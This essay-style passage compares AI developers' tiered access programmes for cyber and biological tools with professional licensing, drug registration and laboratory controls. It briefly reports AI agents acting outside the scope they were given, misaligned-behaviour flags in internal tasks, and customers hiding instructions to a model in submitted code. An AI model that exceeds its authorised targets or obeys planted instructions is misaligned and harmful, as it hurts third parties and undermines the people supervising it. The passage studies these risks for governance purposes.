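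### Anthropic's reasons for refusal

For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic asks for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work and a declaration that they have the security controls for the tier they want. It aims to reply within seven business days, with either a decision or a request for more information. It also publishes five considerations that can make an organisation ineligible:

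- The organisation's main business may lie outside defence, the purpose of the programme.
- Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- The organisation may work in a place where someone could divert the capability or use the law to compel access to it.
- Its customers may be mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic is more cautious about these because the capability is more likely to be passed on or put to another use.
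- It may not meet the requirements of the tier it has applied for, which rise with the level of access.

None of these criteria is about an applicant's skill, and some are not about its honesty either. Anthropic could turn away a capable and well-meaning company because its government might force it to hand over access. Medical boards have little reason to worry about anything similar, because stealing a surgeon's certificate does not give the thief her skill. Someone who takes over an approved account, however, can use everything the model can do. An AI developer therefore has to judge how well applicants will guard their access, as well as how they plan to use it.

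Publishing the considerations helps applicants predict the outcome, but most of the considerations are matters of degree. For example, Anthropic gives no threshold for how much military business is too much. A trainee pilot, by contrast, can check whether he has enough flying hours.

### Reviewing the purpose

Google DeepMind described a fuller version of such a review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The developer would first decide which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists at many academic institutions must submit plans before starting dual-use research. The developer would also check identity documents, lists of known terrorists, news reports and the applicant's past queries to the model. For riskier customers, developers could also find out who really owns the company, as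 banks do.

An applicant's written statement of purpose is easy to invent, so it is weak evidence of intent when they apply. It becomes more useful later, when the developer can compare it with what the user does. For example, an applicant who says he will test his employer's web shop has no obvious reason to study the control system of a water plant.

An applicant's past queries are harder to fake than a statement of intent, though an attacker could build a harmless history or use another account for anything suspicious. Relying on past queries also puts honest new customers at a disadvantage.

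In biology, developers may have to vet users. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters work badly for protein-design tools because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three tiers of checks, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. In the first, research institutions vouch for their scientists. A university knows its staff far better than a software company could, and the FAA relies on flight instructors for much the same reason. But someone whose institution would vouch for them can still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, so no court tested the case.

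### Stricter checks for riskier tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is the most detailed published scheme for matching checks to risk. It comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biosecurity, and divides the tools into four risk levels. Anyone may use the safest tools, and the conditions for access become stricter as a tool gets more useful for causing harm. The conditions also depend on whether the user downloads the whole model or reaches it through an API.

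| Risk level | Example | Full model | Through an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
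| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens, validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

API access is one step easier from level 2 upwards because the developer keeps control of the model.

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer would check her email address or phone number and her link to a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer would verify her identity, for example by video call or official document, and look for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For the strictest category, the developer would check the project itself through grant documents, evidence of institutional support or a call to a colleague who knows the plans.

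Only one item resembles a test of the user's knowledge. Where a reason is required, the developer would check that the user has completed a training module on protecting biological AI tools from misuse, if one exists. Carter and Butchello do not suggest a biology exam.

Publications and well-known employers are convenient evidence of legitimacy, but many honest scientists lack them. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to make the decision. Another said that some scientists may be unwilling to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests.

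The framework rests on case studies, interviews and a workshop, so it is considered expert opinion with no measured error rates. It also depends on developers who may see little benefit in adopting it. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia praises the framework but points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their models openly. A university laboratory that managed access instead would have to pay to run the service and would get little credit for it.

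Some organisations are nevertheless trying to put the idea into practice. NTI plans to define the risk levels more precisely and to help build a platform that demonstrates managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to require stricter verification for the riskier data and tools on its own pandemic-preparedness platform.

### 100,000 applicants

The difficulty that Dershowitz saw in 1972 applies to all these checks, probably more severely. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check that stopped 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the others would be remarkably accurate by the standards of the Connecticut study, but it would stop 90 malicious people and wrongly reject 4,995 others.

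The screening stops 90 attackers and admits 10. It also turns away 4,995 legitimate users, about 55 for every attacker it stops.

The general formula is:

*legitimate users rejected per attacker stopped = f(1 − p) / (s × p)*

Here *p* is the malicious share of applicants, *s* is the share of malicious applicants whom the check stops, and *f* is the share of legitimate applicants whom it wrongly rejects. If *s* and *f* stay the same, the result depends almost entirely on how common attackers are:

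| Malicious applicants per 100,000 | Stopped | Admitted | Legitimate users rejected | Rejected per attacker stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 55.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 | about 555 |

The number of legitimate users who lose out hardly changes, while the number of attackers kept out falls from 9,000 to nine. Developers do not know which row describes their own applicants, because successful attackers do not identify themselves and developers rarely find out whether a rejected applicant was an attacker. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide for applicants gives a rejection rate.

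Whether 55 to one is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a law graduate can prevent her from ever becoming a lawyer. A security researcher whom OpenAI rejects can still use its ordinary models, though she may be unable to finish some of her work. Turning away 55 scientists would be well worth it to stop one attacker who could start an epidemic, but probably not to stop one who would only have defaced a few websites.

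The average also doesn't show which applicants are rejected. Suppose that 10,000 of the legitimate applicants work alone or for little-known institutions. If the check rejected 30 per cent of them and 2.2 per cent of the other legitimate applicants, the total would still be 4,995. Developers that rely on affiliation should expect a similar pattern, because these applicants have either no affiliation or a little-known one.

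Reviewing rejections by hand can reduce the number of legitimate users turned away. Suppose that staff review all 5,085 rejections, readmit 90 per cent of the legitimate users and mistakenly readmit 10 per cent of the attackers. About 500 legitimate users would still be rejected, or six for every attacker stopped, but staff would have to carry out thousands of reviews and nine more attackers would gain access. The developer can also check fewer people. One option in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is to check permission only when a user tries to reach a dual-use capability, so most customers would never need a review.

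The example assumes that each attacker applies once. If an attacker can reapply under new names, and each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, he has a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. Identity checks are therefore valuable even though they reveal little about intent, because they make it much harder for someone to try again after a rejection or to come back after the developer has withdrawn his access.

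### Where a competence test would help

A skilled attacker would pass a competence test, and the approval might make him look more trustworthy. But the test could stop an unskilled attacker, which matters because some of the fear about frontier models is that they will let people with little training do what previously took an expert. Someone who cannot explain how to handle a virus safely would fail a virology exam, whatever his reasons for taking it.

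But the same test would exclude inexperienced defenders, who may also gain the most from the model. The only IT employee at a small hospital might fail a test written for professional penetration testers. The test would also have to be supervised, because an applicant could use another AI model to answer an online test.

The case for testing competence is stronger where the danger is carelessness. Developers increasingly offer agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. A security tester might ask an agent to attack her client's network but mistype the range of addresses, so that it attacks a neighbouring company as well. OpenAI knows who she is and her purpose is legitimate, so checking her identity and intent would not have prevented the mistake, but training and a practical test might have.

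Cybersecurity has no licensed profession that developers could borrow an exam from, so they would have to design the test themselves or find someone to do it. In the Canadian results, the written problems that best predicted complaints concentrated on the decisions where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes. A test for users of agents could likewise have applicants confirm what they are authorised to attack, limit what the agent can reach and stop it when it goes wrong. Questions about how language models work would probably be less predictive.

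The test would also need enough exercises to judge people fairly. The Canadian examiners originally judged communication on three or four cases, but Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that it would take 10 to 14 to pass or fail someone fairly. A developer might need a similar number of exercises, and would have to revise them whenever a new model made different mistakes.

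## Who holds the permission: a person, an organisation or a software agent

A medical licence is issued to one doctor, who keeps it when she changes hospitals and may not lend it to a colleague. If her carelessness harms a patient, the medical board can act against her alone. Pilots' and lawyers' licences are also personal.

The most permissive access tiers for AI models are generally reserved for organisations. OpenAI takes applications for Daybreak Red only from businesses, although some individuals may have access as an exception. Anthropic gives Red Team Access and Specialized Access only to organisations, so individuals can get Defense Access at most. Once the developer has approved an organisation, the organisation's administrators choose which employees will use the model.

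### What an organisation adds

When OpenAI approves a company for special access, the access is off at first, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The owner of the company's workspace must turn it on for approved users and groups, and the owner of its API account must turn it on for approved projects.

Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. An administrator can add a colleague without a new application if the colleague belongs to the team the organisation named when it applied. On Anthropic's developer platform, administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the special access in every workspace until its user count is back within the limit. Anthropic can therefore control how widely a firm shares access without vetting every user itself.

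Organisations can protect their access better than most individuals can. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. A freelancer can buy a security key, but she can't usefully run a background check on herself, and she has no security department to notice overnight that someone in another country is using her account.

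The organisation also signs the contract. If an employee misuses the model, the developer can claim against a company that has assets and perhaps insurance, whereas a lone researcher might have neither. This helps the developer more than it helps the people the employee attacks. A hospital that loses its records in such an attack is not a party to the contract and would have to sue under the general law.

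### What happens to the individual

Suppose a tester at an approved firm uses the model to break into a competitor's network. The developer can withdraw the firm's access, but that could stop the work of 74 colleagues who did nothing wrong. The firm can also dismiss him, which affects only him, though another approved firm may then hire him without knowing why he left. A medical board's decision follows a doctor to the next job, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide describes a personal record that would follow the tester in the same way.

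An honest tester's good record doesn't follow her either. If she moves to another approved firm, an administrator there can add her to the team, but she has to begin again if she starts her own. Anthropic asks a testing firm for evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a software vulnerability. A small firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, show recent work and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. As a sole trader, she could not meet that last condition, however good she was.

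Anthropic sets no examination, but it does consider competence by accepting certificates from private bodies, including the OSCP and GPEN. It treats them as evidence about the firm, so when a certified tester leaves, the firm may keep an approval that depended partly on her skill, while she has no approval of her own.

The professions often license both people and organisations. An American airline needs an operating certificate from the FAA, and each of its pilots needs a certificate too. The FAA can ground one pilot and leave the airline flying, or close an airline whose pilots are all qualified. Two American systems for controlling dangerous materials have more detailed rules for combining personal and organisational permission. They are also closer to model access than an ordinary licence, because both control who can get hold of something that a thief or a corrupt insider could misuse.

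### Prescribing controlled drugs

A state medical licence lets a doctor prescribe most medicines, but to prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, she must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal agency. Under a federal statute quoted in a DEA decision, the agency registers practitioners whom their state has authorised, and may revoke a registration if the state withdraws that authority. In one order on govinfo, the agency revoked a Colorado doctor's registration for this reason, without having to show that the doctor had misused any drugs.

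Under the eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances*, a practitioner pays $888 for a registration that normally lasts three years. The practitioner must also complete a set course of training once. The registration covers drugs in Schedules II to V, the four legal categories that include accepted medicines. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use in the United States, and a scientist who wants to study one needs a separate research registration and an approved research plan.

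A doctor's DEA registration is also tied to an address. She needs a separate one for each principal place of practice where she gives out or administers controlled drugs. She doesn't need another for a second office in the same state if she only writes prescriptions there and keeps no stock. DEA guidance lets her travel to unregistered places within the state to treat patients, within limits. These rules depend more on where the drugs are kept than on where the doctor works, since inspectors need to know where to find the stock.

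This makes it harder to move between states. The U.S. Department of Justice, which includes the DEA, describes two options for a doctor who takes temporary work in another state. She can use the registration of the hospital where she will work, or ask the DEA to transfer her own to the new state. The DEA investigates a transfer request as it would a new application.

The hospital option is the most useful part of the system for AI developers. Under the eCFR's *Exemption of agents and employees; affiliated practitioners*, a hospital can hold the registration and let its doctors prescribe under it. The hospital must first verify that state law allows each doctor to prescribe, and the doctor must stay within the scope of the job. The hospital adds a code for each doctor to the end of its registration number, as in "APO123456-10", so that every prescription can be traced to one doctor. It must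 keep a current list of the codes and show it on request to the police or to another registered business, such as a pharmacy that doubts a prescription.

The eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* also limits a doctor's permission by purpose. She may prescribe a controlled drug only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice, and she may not write a prescription to stock her own clinic. Pharmacists share the responsibility, and one who knowingly fills a sham prescription faces the same penalties as the doctor who wrote it.

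An AI developer is in some ways like a pharmacist. It keeps control of the dangerous item, receives each request and can refuse it. But a pharmacist sees the patient's name and the dose, and can ring the doctor. The developer may see a stretch of code with no sign of who owns it, and receives too many requests for a person to consider each one.

### Registering a laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program controls pathogens and toxins that could cause a disaster, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. The registration belongs to the institution, usually a university, company or government laboratory, and lasts for up to three years. It covers particular agents and activities at a particular location, which may be one room or a group of buildings. A laboratory has to amend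 its registration before it works with a virus, or in a room, that the registration doesn't cover.

Each institution names a responsible official, who must have the authority to act on its behalf and be on site often enough to make sure it follows the rules. The official arranges yearly inspections, reports thefts and losses, and tells the government when the institution ends someone's access.

Everyone who will have access to the agents, including the responsible official, also needs personal approval. Each person sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI, which searches its databases for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. The government then refuses access or grants it for up to three years. The laboratory remains responsible for training. An approved scientist who will work temporarily at another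 registered laboratory can ask the government, through the responsible official, to confirm the approval to that laboratory.

Like the character reviews for lawyers, the FBI's check finds only what somebody has recorded. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, had worked lawfully with anthrax for years. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, and to keep watching for warning signs afterwards. Colleagues are better placed than someone checking a database to notice that a person has become unstable, although they may be reluctant to report a friend.

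The table compares the two systems with Anthropic's Red Team Access.

| | DEA registration | Select agent registration | Red Team Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder | A doctor, or a hospital for its doctors | A laboratory | An organisation |
| Person | State licence, with a code for each doctor who uses a hospital's registration | FBI screening of everyone with access, and a responsible official | Members of a named team, with background checks that the organisation vouches for |
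| Place | Each principal address where the doctor gives out drugs | Listed rooms or buildings | No address, but the organisation's own accounts, devices and network controls |
| Purpose | Legitimate medical treatment | Listed agents and activities | Authorised security testing, for the organisation itself unless Anthropic approves more |

The largest difference is who checks the individual. A government agency does it in the laboratory, while Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for Red Team Access. Government screening works for select agents partly because only a few hundred institutions take part. Anthropic expects far more organisations than that to need advanced tools, so the FBI could hardly screen all their users. It might be able to screen Specialized Access users, since each organisation can have no more than 25, and the US government already helps to review those organisations.

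The hospital's code would be much easier to copy. A developer could let the firm hold the approval but require every request to carry an identifier for one person. If that person misused the model, the developer could block them at every firm without blocking their colleagues. It would also be easy to require a responsible official. Anthropic already asks companies with their own attack-testing teams to name the team's lead, but leading a team is a smaller duty than answering to a regulator for everyone with access.

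### Answering for assistants

Doctors and lawyers delegate some of their work, so their professions have rules about what they may hand over. In California a medical assistant may give certain injections if a supervising practitioner has authorised them and is in the building, but may not diagnose. Similarly, under the DEA's rules in the eCFR, a doctor who works for another doctor may administer controlled drugs under the employer's registration but may not write prescriptions under it. In both cases a person may carry out a decision that someone with fuller permission has made.

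Lawyers have more freedom in what they delegate, if they supervise it. Most states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer who supervises a paralegal must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the paralegal's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. She is responsible for the paralegal's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the damage and did nothing. Separately, an employer usually has to compensate people whom an employee harms in the course of the job, even if the supervisor was careful.

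These rules let clients benefit from a licence they do not hold. Security firms want their clients to benefit from access to models in the same way, because most of these firms work for other companies. A small manufacturer may never qualify for Red Team Access, or want it, but could hire a firm that has it.

### Services and products for other people

Anthropic requires separate permission for work done for customers. Ordinary approval covers a firm's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research for "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. To serve customers, a firm must apply again for each service or product, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements by how directly the customer can access the model.

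| | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | The firm's software, within limits that the firm has built | Results, but never the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly the raw output | Not open |

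A managed service works much like a law firm. The customer describes a problem, and the firm's staff do the work with whatever help they choose and hand over a report they have checked. The customer never instructs the model. A malicious customer could still claim to own someone else's system, but would have to deceive the staff, who can ask for proof.

With a constrained product, such as a scanner that looks for flaws in a customer's code, the firm's staff don't need to review each job, so safety depends on how well the firm has designed the product. Customers who can hide instructions to the model in the code they submit may still be able to direct it. This may be why Anthropic has moved slowly. In October 2026 it accepted applications only for managed services. It has since begun accepting constrained products, provided they are for defensive work and their data is retained for monitoring.

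An unconstrained product could let customers write their own prompts, which would give people the developer had never checked almost all the access that the approved firm was vetted to obtain. A medical board would not let a surgeon rent out her licence, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its place.

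OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers resell access, build it into a product or use it for outside customers. They may test someone else's system if they have explicit permission, but OpenAI does not count security services sold to others as internal work. It directs firms that sell such services to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

Findings are harder to contain than access to the model. A flaw in a widely used program affects everyone who runs it, including companies that have no connection with the firm that found it. Anthropic at first restricted what Glasswing partners could share. In May 2026 it let them tell others who might be exposed to the same threats, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). A warning lets the recipient repair one flaw without giving them access to the model, which they could use to look for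 more. But an attacker who sees the warning before the repair is ready can exploit the flaw.

### When the user is a program

So far the user has been a person, even where a company holds the approval. In much security work with frontier models, however, a firm's own software sends the requests, without anyone typing them. OpenAI provides for this by letting "approved users or services" use the API with a key, a string of characters that identifies the project. The key shows that a request came from an approved project, but not who initiated it.

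Anthropic requires organisations to turn API keys off for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. It recommends a system in which programs authenticate with short-lived credentials, which are of little use if stolen. This improves security, but the system still confirms only the identity of a program.

A software agent could not hold a licence in any useful sense. Licensing influences doctors partly because they could lose their livelihood. If a developer revoked an agent's permission, the firm using it could start another copy within seconds, and nobody would have lost anything. Someone else has to answer for what the agent does. The rules for assistants such as paralegals are the obvious model, but an imperfect one, because a paralegal has a conscience and a job to protect, and works slowly enough for a lawyer to read the drafts before they go out, while an agent may take hundreds of actions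 before its supervisor looks at the first.

Supervision also can't correct for a tool that doesn't do what its user tells it. In aviation, the FAA deals with this separately from certifying pilots, by approving the design of the aircraft and issuing an airworthiness certificate for each one built. The pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft is fit to fly, but she isn't expected to find a mistake in the design of the wing. Her certificate is evidence only about her, and her skill may not prevent a crash if the aircraft is badly designed.

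Developers' access programmes mostly check the applicant. When OpenAI or Anthropic approves a security firm, it has learned something about the firm's identity, its purpose and how well it guards its accounts, but nothing about whether the model will attack only the systems the firm names.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents had sometimes acted outside the scope they were given.

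Approved users may be less protected than the public from an agent that goes too far, because the higher tiers relax some of the safeguards that might stop it. The firms with the best reasons for access may therefore be the most exposed.

Developers decide which models each tier may use mainly by how much harm a person could do with them. An airworthiness certificate for agents would instead show whether the model keeps to the limits an honest user sets. It would be hard to write because developers replace models within months, while an aircraft design stays in service for decades, and because the same model can behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools. A certificate would probably have to cover a model together with the tools and permissions it had during testing, and would lapse when any of them changed.

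For now, most of the responsibility falls on the customer. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope, and its policy on cyber abuse covers activity "in excess of granted authorization". A tester could have to answer for her agent breaking into a neighbouring company even if she gave it the right instructions. It would be fairer to divide the blame as aviation does, with the tester responsible for the targets she set and how closely she supervised the agent, and the developer responsible if the model ignored a clear limit.

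Some existing conditions would help regardless of who was at fault. OpenAI advises new customers to start with a narrow task, name the people who will run and review it, and keep a person involved in decisions with serious consequences. The limits on outgoing connections that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access may be more dependable, because they do not rely on anyone noticing a mistake in time. If the firm's network allows connections only to the client's systems, an agent that picks another target should be unable to reach it.

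## Scope of practice: what each tier permits

OpenAI and Anthropic let an approved firm use a model only for the purposes its tier permits, much as a licence limits a professional to a scope of practice. The professions set scope in very different ways.

### Ratings, privileges and reserved activities

A new private pilot who trained in a single-engine aeroplane may fly only single-engine aeroplanes, and only in weather clear enough to see where she is going. She needs another rating to fly a helicopter and another to fly an aeroplane with two engines. Any jet, and almost any aircraft weighing more than 12,500 pounds at take-off, requires a type rating, which covers one model or a family of related ones. To fly in cloud, she needs an instrument rating, which takes 40 hours of instrument practice and two more tests. For smaller changes, such as moving to a more powerful engine, she needs only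 an instructor's signature in her logbook.

A pilot also loses some permissions if she doesn't use them. To carry passengers, she must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same class of aircraft in the previous 90 days. If she hasn't, she may still fly alone to make them. To keep flying in cloud, she must have completed six instrument approaches and some other exercises in the previous six months. She must also complete a review with an instructor every two years.

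A doctor's licence covers any operation, but before she can operate in a hospital, it must grant her privileges, a list of the procedures she may perform there. Doctors on its staff review her training and her experience of each procedure, and the hospital's governing body decides. A surgeon might receive privileges to remove gallbladders, but not to use a surgical robot until a colleague has watched her first few cases. The hospital reviews the list every two or three years. Privileges apply only within the hospital, so a doctor whom no hospital would allow to operate may still perform liposuction in her own clinic, subject to state rules on premises and anaesthesia.

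For American lawyers the main limit on practice is geographical. A Californian lawyer may not open an office in Nevada without being admitted there, though a Nevada court can let her appear in a single case alongside a local lawyer. Within California she may both draft wills and defend murder charges. Professional rules require her to be competent, but she mostly judges that herself. Patents are an exception, because the federal patent office has its own examination and requires a technical background from anyone who represents inventors before it.

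England instead lists six legal activities that only authorised people may carry out: conducting litigation, speaking in court, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. A single qualification does not cover all six. A new solicitor may speak for clients in the lower courts but needs a further qualification for the higher ones, and a barrister needs extra authorisation to conduct litigation.

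### OpenAI's tiers and models

OpenAI describes its tiers by task. With an ordinary account, a user can review and patch code and plan for possible attacks. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware, responding to an intrusion and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and for developing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

What a user gets also depends on the model. The table shows what OpenAI's help page listed on 30 November 2026. "Standard" means the safeguards that apply to the public, and "reduced" means that the model should refuse fewer requests for security work.

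| Model | Ordinary account | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
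| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval for this model |

Blue therefore changes nothing on the newest general models. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Before the release, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first and that Blue users would follow. By late November, only Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval had benefited. The others had to choose between a newer model with the same safeguards that applied to the public and an older one that refused less.

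GPT-6 Cyber comes closest to needing a type rating, since even a Red organisation needs specific approval to use it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. But a pilot earns a type rating by showing that she can fly the aircraft, whereas the extra conditions in OpenAI's onboarding guide are about security. For example, API requests must by default come from network addresses on an approved list. There is also no recency rule, so an individual does not lose Blue access for going a year without testing a network. She can lose it if her account no longer has a suitable security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

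### Anthropic's tiers

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, from its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet families. They differ in the work that the safeguards allow, which Anthropic sets out as follows:

- Defense Access covers responding to incidents, analysing malware, building systems to detect attacks, and assessing and validating vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing, imitating a known attacker's methods, and developing exploits and other offensive tools.
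- Specialized Access covers authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks, and research into the most severe techniques.

To qualify for Specialized Access, even a company that operates a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic advises organisations to give the top tier only to the few people whose work is still blocked in the tier below, roughly as a hospital grants privileges.

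No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion or election interference. The approval covers only cybersecurity, so even Specialized Access leaves the biology safeguards in place.

Anthropic's approach resembles the English list of reserved activities, because the activity determines which permission the user needs. Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line between defence and attack in slightly different places. Anthropic puts validating vulnerabilities in its lowest tier, while OpenAI puts "exploit validation" in Red. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since a tester can sometimes confirm a flaw without building a working attack, but she would have to find out what each company means.

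### The completion-rate test

GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's internal test, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent.

Both Cyber models belong to Red, so a tester with the same permission for each could still have got very different results. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts the cookies in Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused it, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with or without Blue.

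The test measures how often a model answers such requests, not how well it does the work. Red users do not always get a more skilled model. On ExploitBench, where an agent must develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did best in the standard setting. It also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber in a test of finding and reporting flaws, although GPT-5.6-Cyber won on other tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* wrongly reported that the specialised model came first on everything. Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol builds exploits in a benchmark but refuses nearly every request in the completion test, so the wording and setting of a request seem to matter a great deal.

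OpenAI wrote the requests, ran the test and sells the access it compared. Its announcement does not give the number of requests or the grading method, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. The requests come mainly from the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the 2 per cent does not mean that Blue is almost useless.

### A tester with Blue approval

Suppose a company discovers a flaw in one of its servers and hires a tester with Blue approval to find out whether an attacker could exploit it. The model can read the server's code, explain the flaw, estimate its severity and later check the repair. But Blue does not support determining whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported when OpenAI introduced the tier. The tester needs Red for that, and she cannot apply for it as an individual.

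Her choice of model also affects what she can do. If she picks GPT-6.2 Astra because it is the newest, she gets the same safeguards as the public. GPT-6 Sol refuses less under Blue but may still refuse to build the exploit. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests that new customers check their access by asking for a demonstration exploit, for use only on their own machine, of a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The guide does not guarantee that the model will build it. The model may instead decline and offer to write a program that checks for the flaw without attacking it. If the server's flaw is already publicly known, such a program might be all the client needs.

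If the tester works through a company's API account, an owner of the account must first turn on Blue for her project, which cannot be the account's default project. Her software must use that project's key and should specify Blue in the request. If the settings are wrong, the request may fail or run under the standard safeguards.

She also needs the client's permission, because OpenAI forbids testing other people's systems without it. The client has signed a contract that lists the server's address and the dates of the test, but the request settings contain no proof of this permission. Since she is selling a service, she would also need to work under the separate partner programme through which OpenAI allows customer work with its cyber models.

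| | What the job requires | What OpenAI's software can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier | Red | Her tier, but it has to judge from the content whether a request needs Red |
| Model | One with reduced refusals under Red | The model she has chosen |
| Project | Daybreak switched on, and the right key | Both |
| Client's permission | Agreement from someone with authority over the server | Only what she tells the model |
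| Work for a client | Approval as a partner | Whether she has it, but usually not whom the work is for |

The software can check the settings that OpenAI created. It cannot check the client's consent, which is what makes the test lawful.

### Who owns the target

A server's address does not reveal whether its owner has agreed to a test. People misjudge consent even when they meet face to face. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from Coalfire, a security firm, to try to break into a county courthouse. The sheriff arrested them because the county owned the building and had not agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

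For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Authorisation is the right thing to check, but Anthropic still relies only on the team's own confirmation.

A developer could ask for proof of permission from the target itself. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites already do something similar, often by having the applicant place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site could do. An agent could look for a similar code, with the agreed dates, before it tested a server. This check would catch mistyped addresses and many false claims of permission. It would not help when a tester examines a copy of a program on her own computer, because an exploit that works on her copy may work against everyone else who runs the program.

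Other measures keep an agent within limits that someone has already set. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Alex Goller of Illumio, which sells network controls, told Infosecurity Magazine that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". His view supports network limits like those Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, but a malicious customer would set the limits to allow whatever he wanted to do.

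### Before the act or after it

Software can block a request outside the user's scope of practice before an AI model answers it, which is an advantage where the harm would be irreversible, as in an epidemic. By contrast, nothing in the cockpit stops a pilot without an instrument rating from flying into a cloud, though the FAA can suspend her certificate afterwards if it finds out. Medicine has more barriers than aviation, since a hospital can refuse to schedule an operation outside a surgeon's privileges, but a doctor meets few of them in her own clinic.

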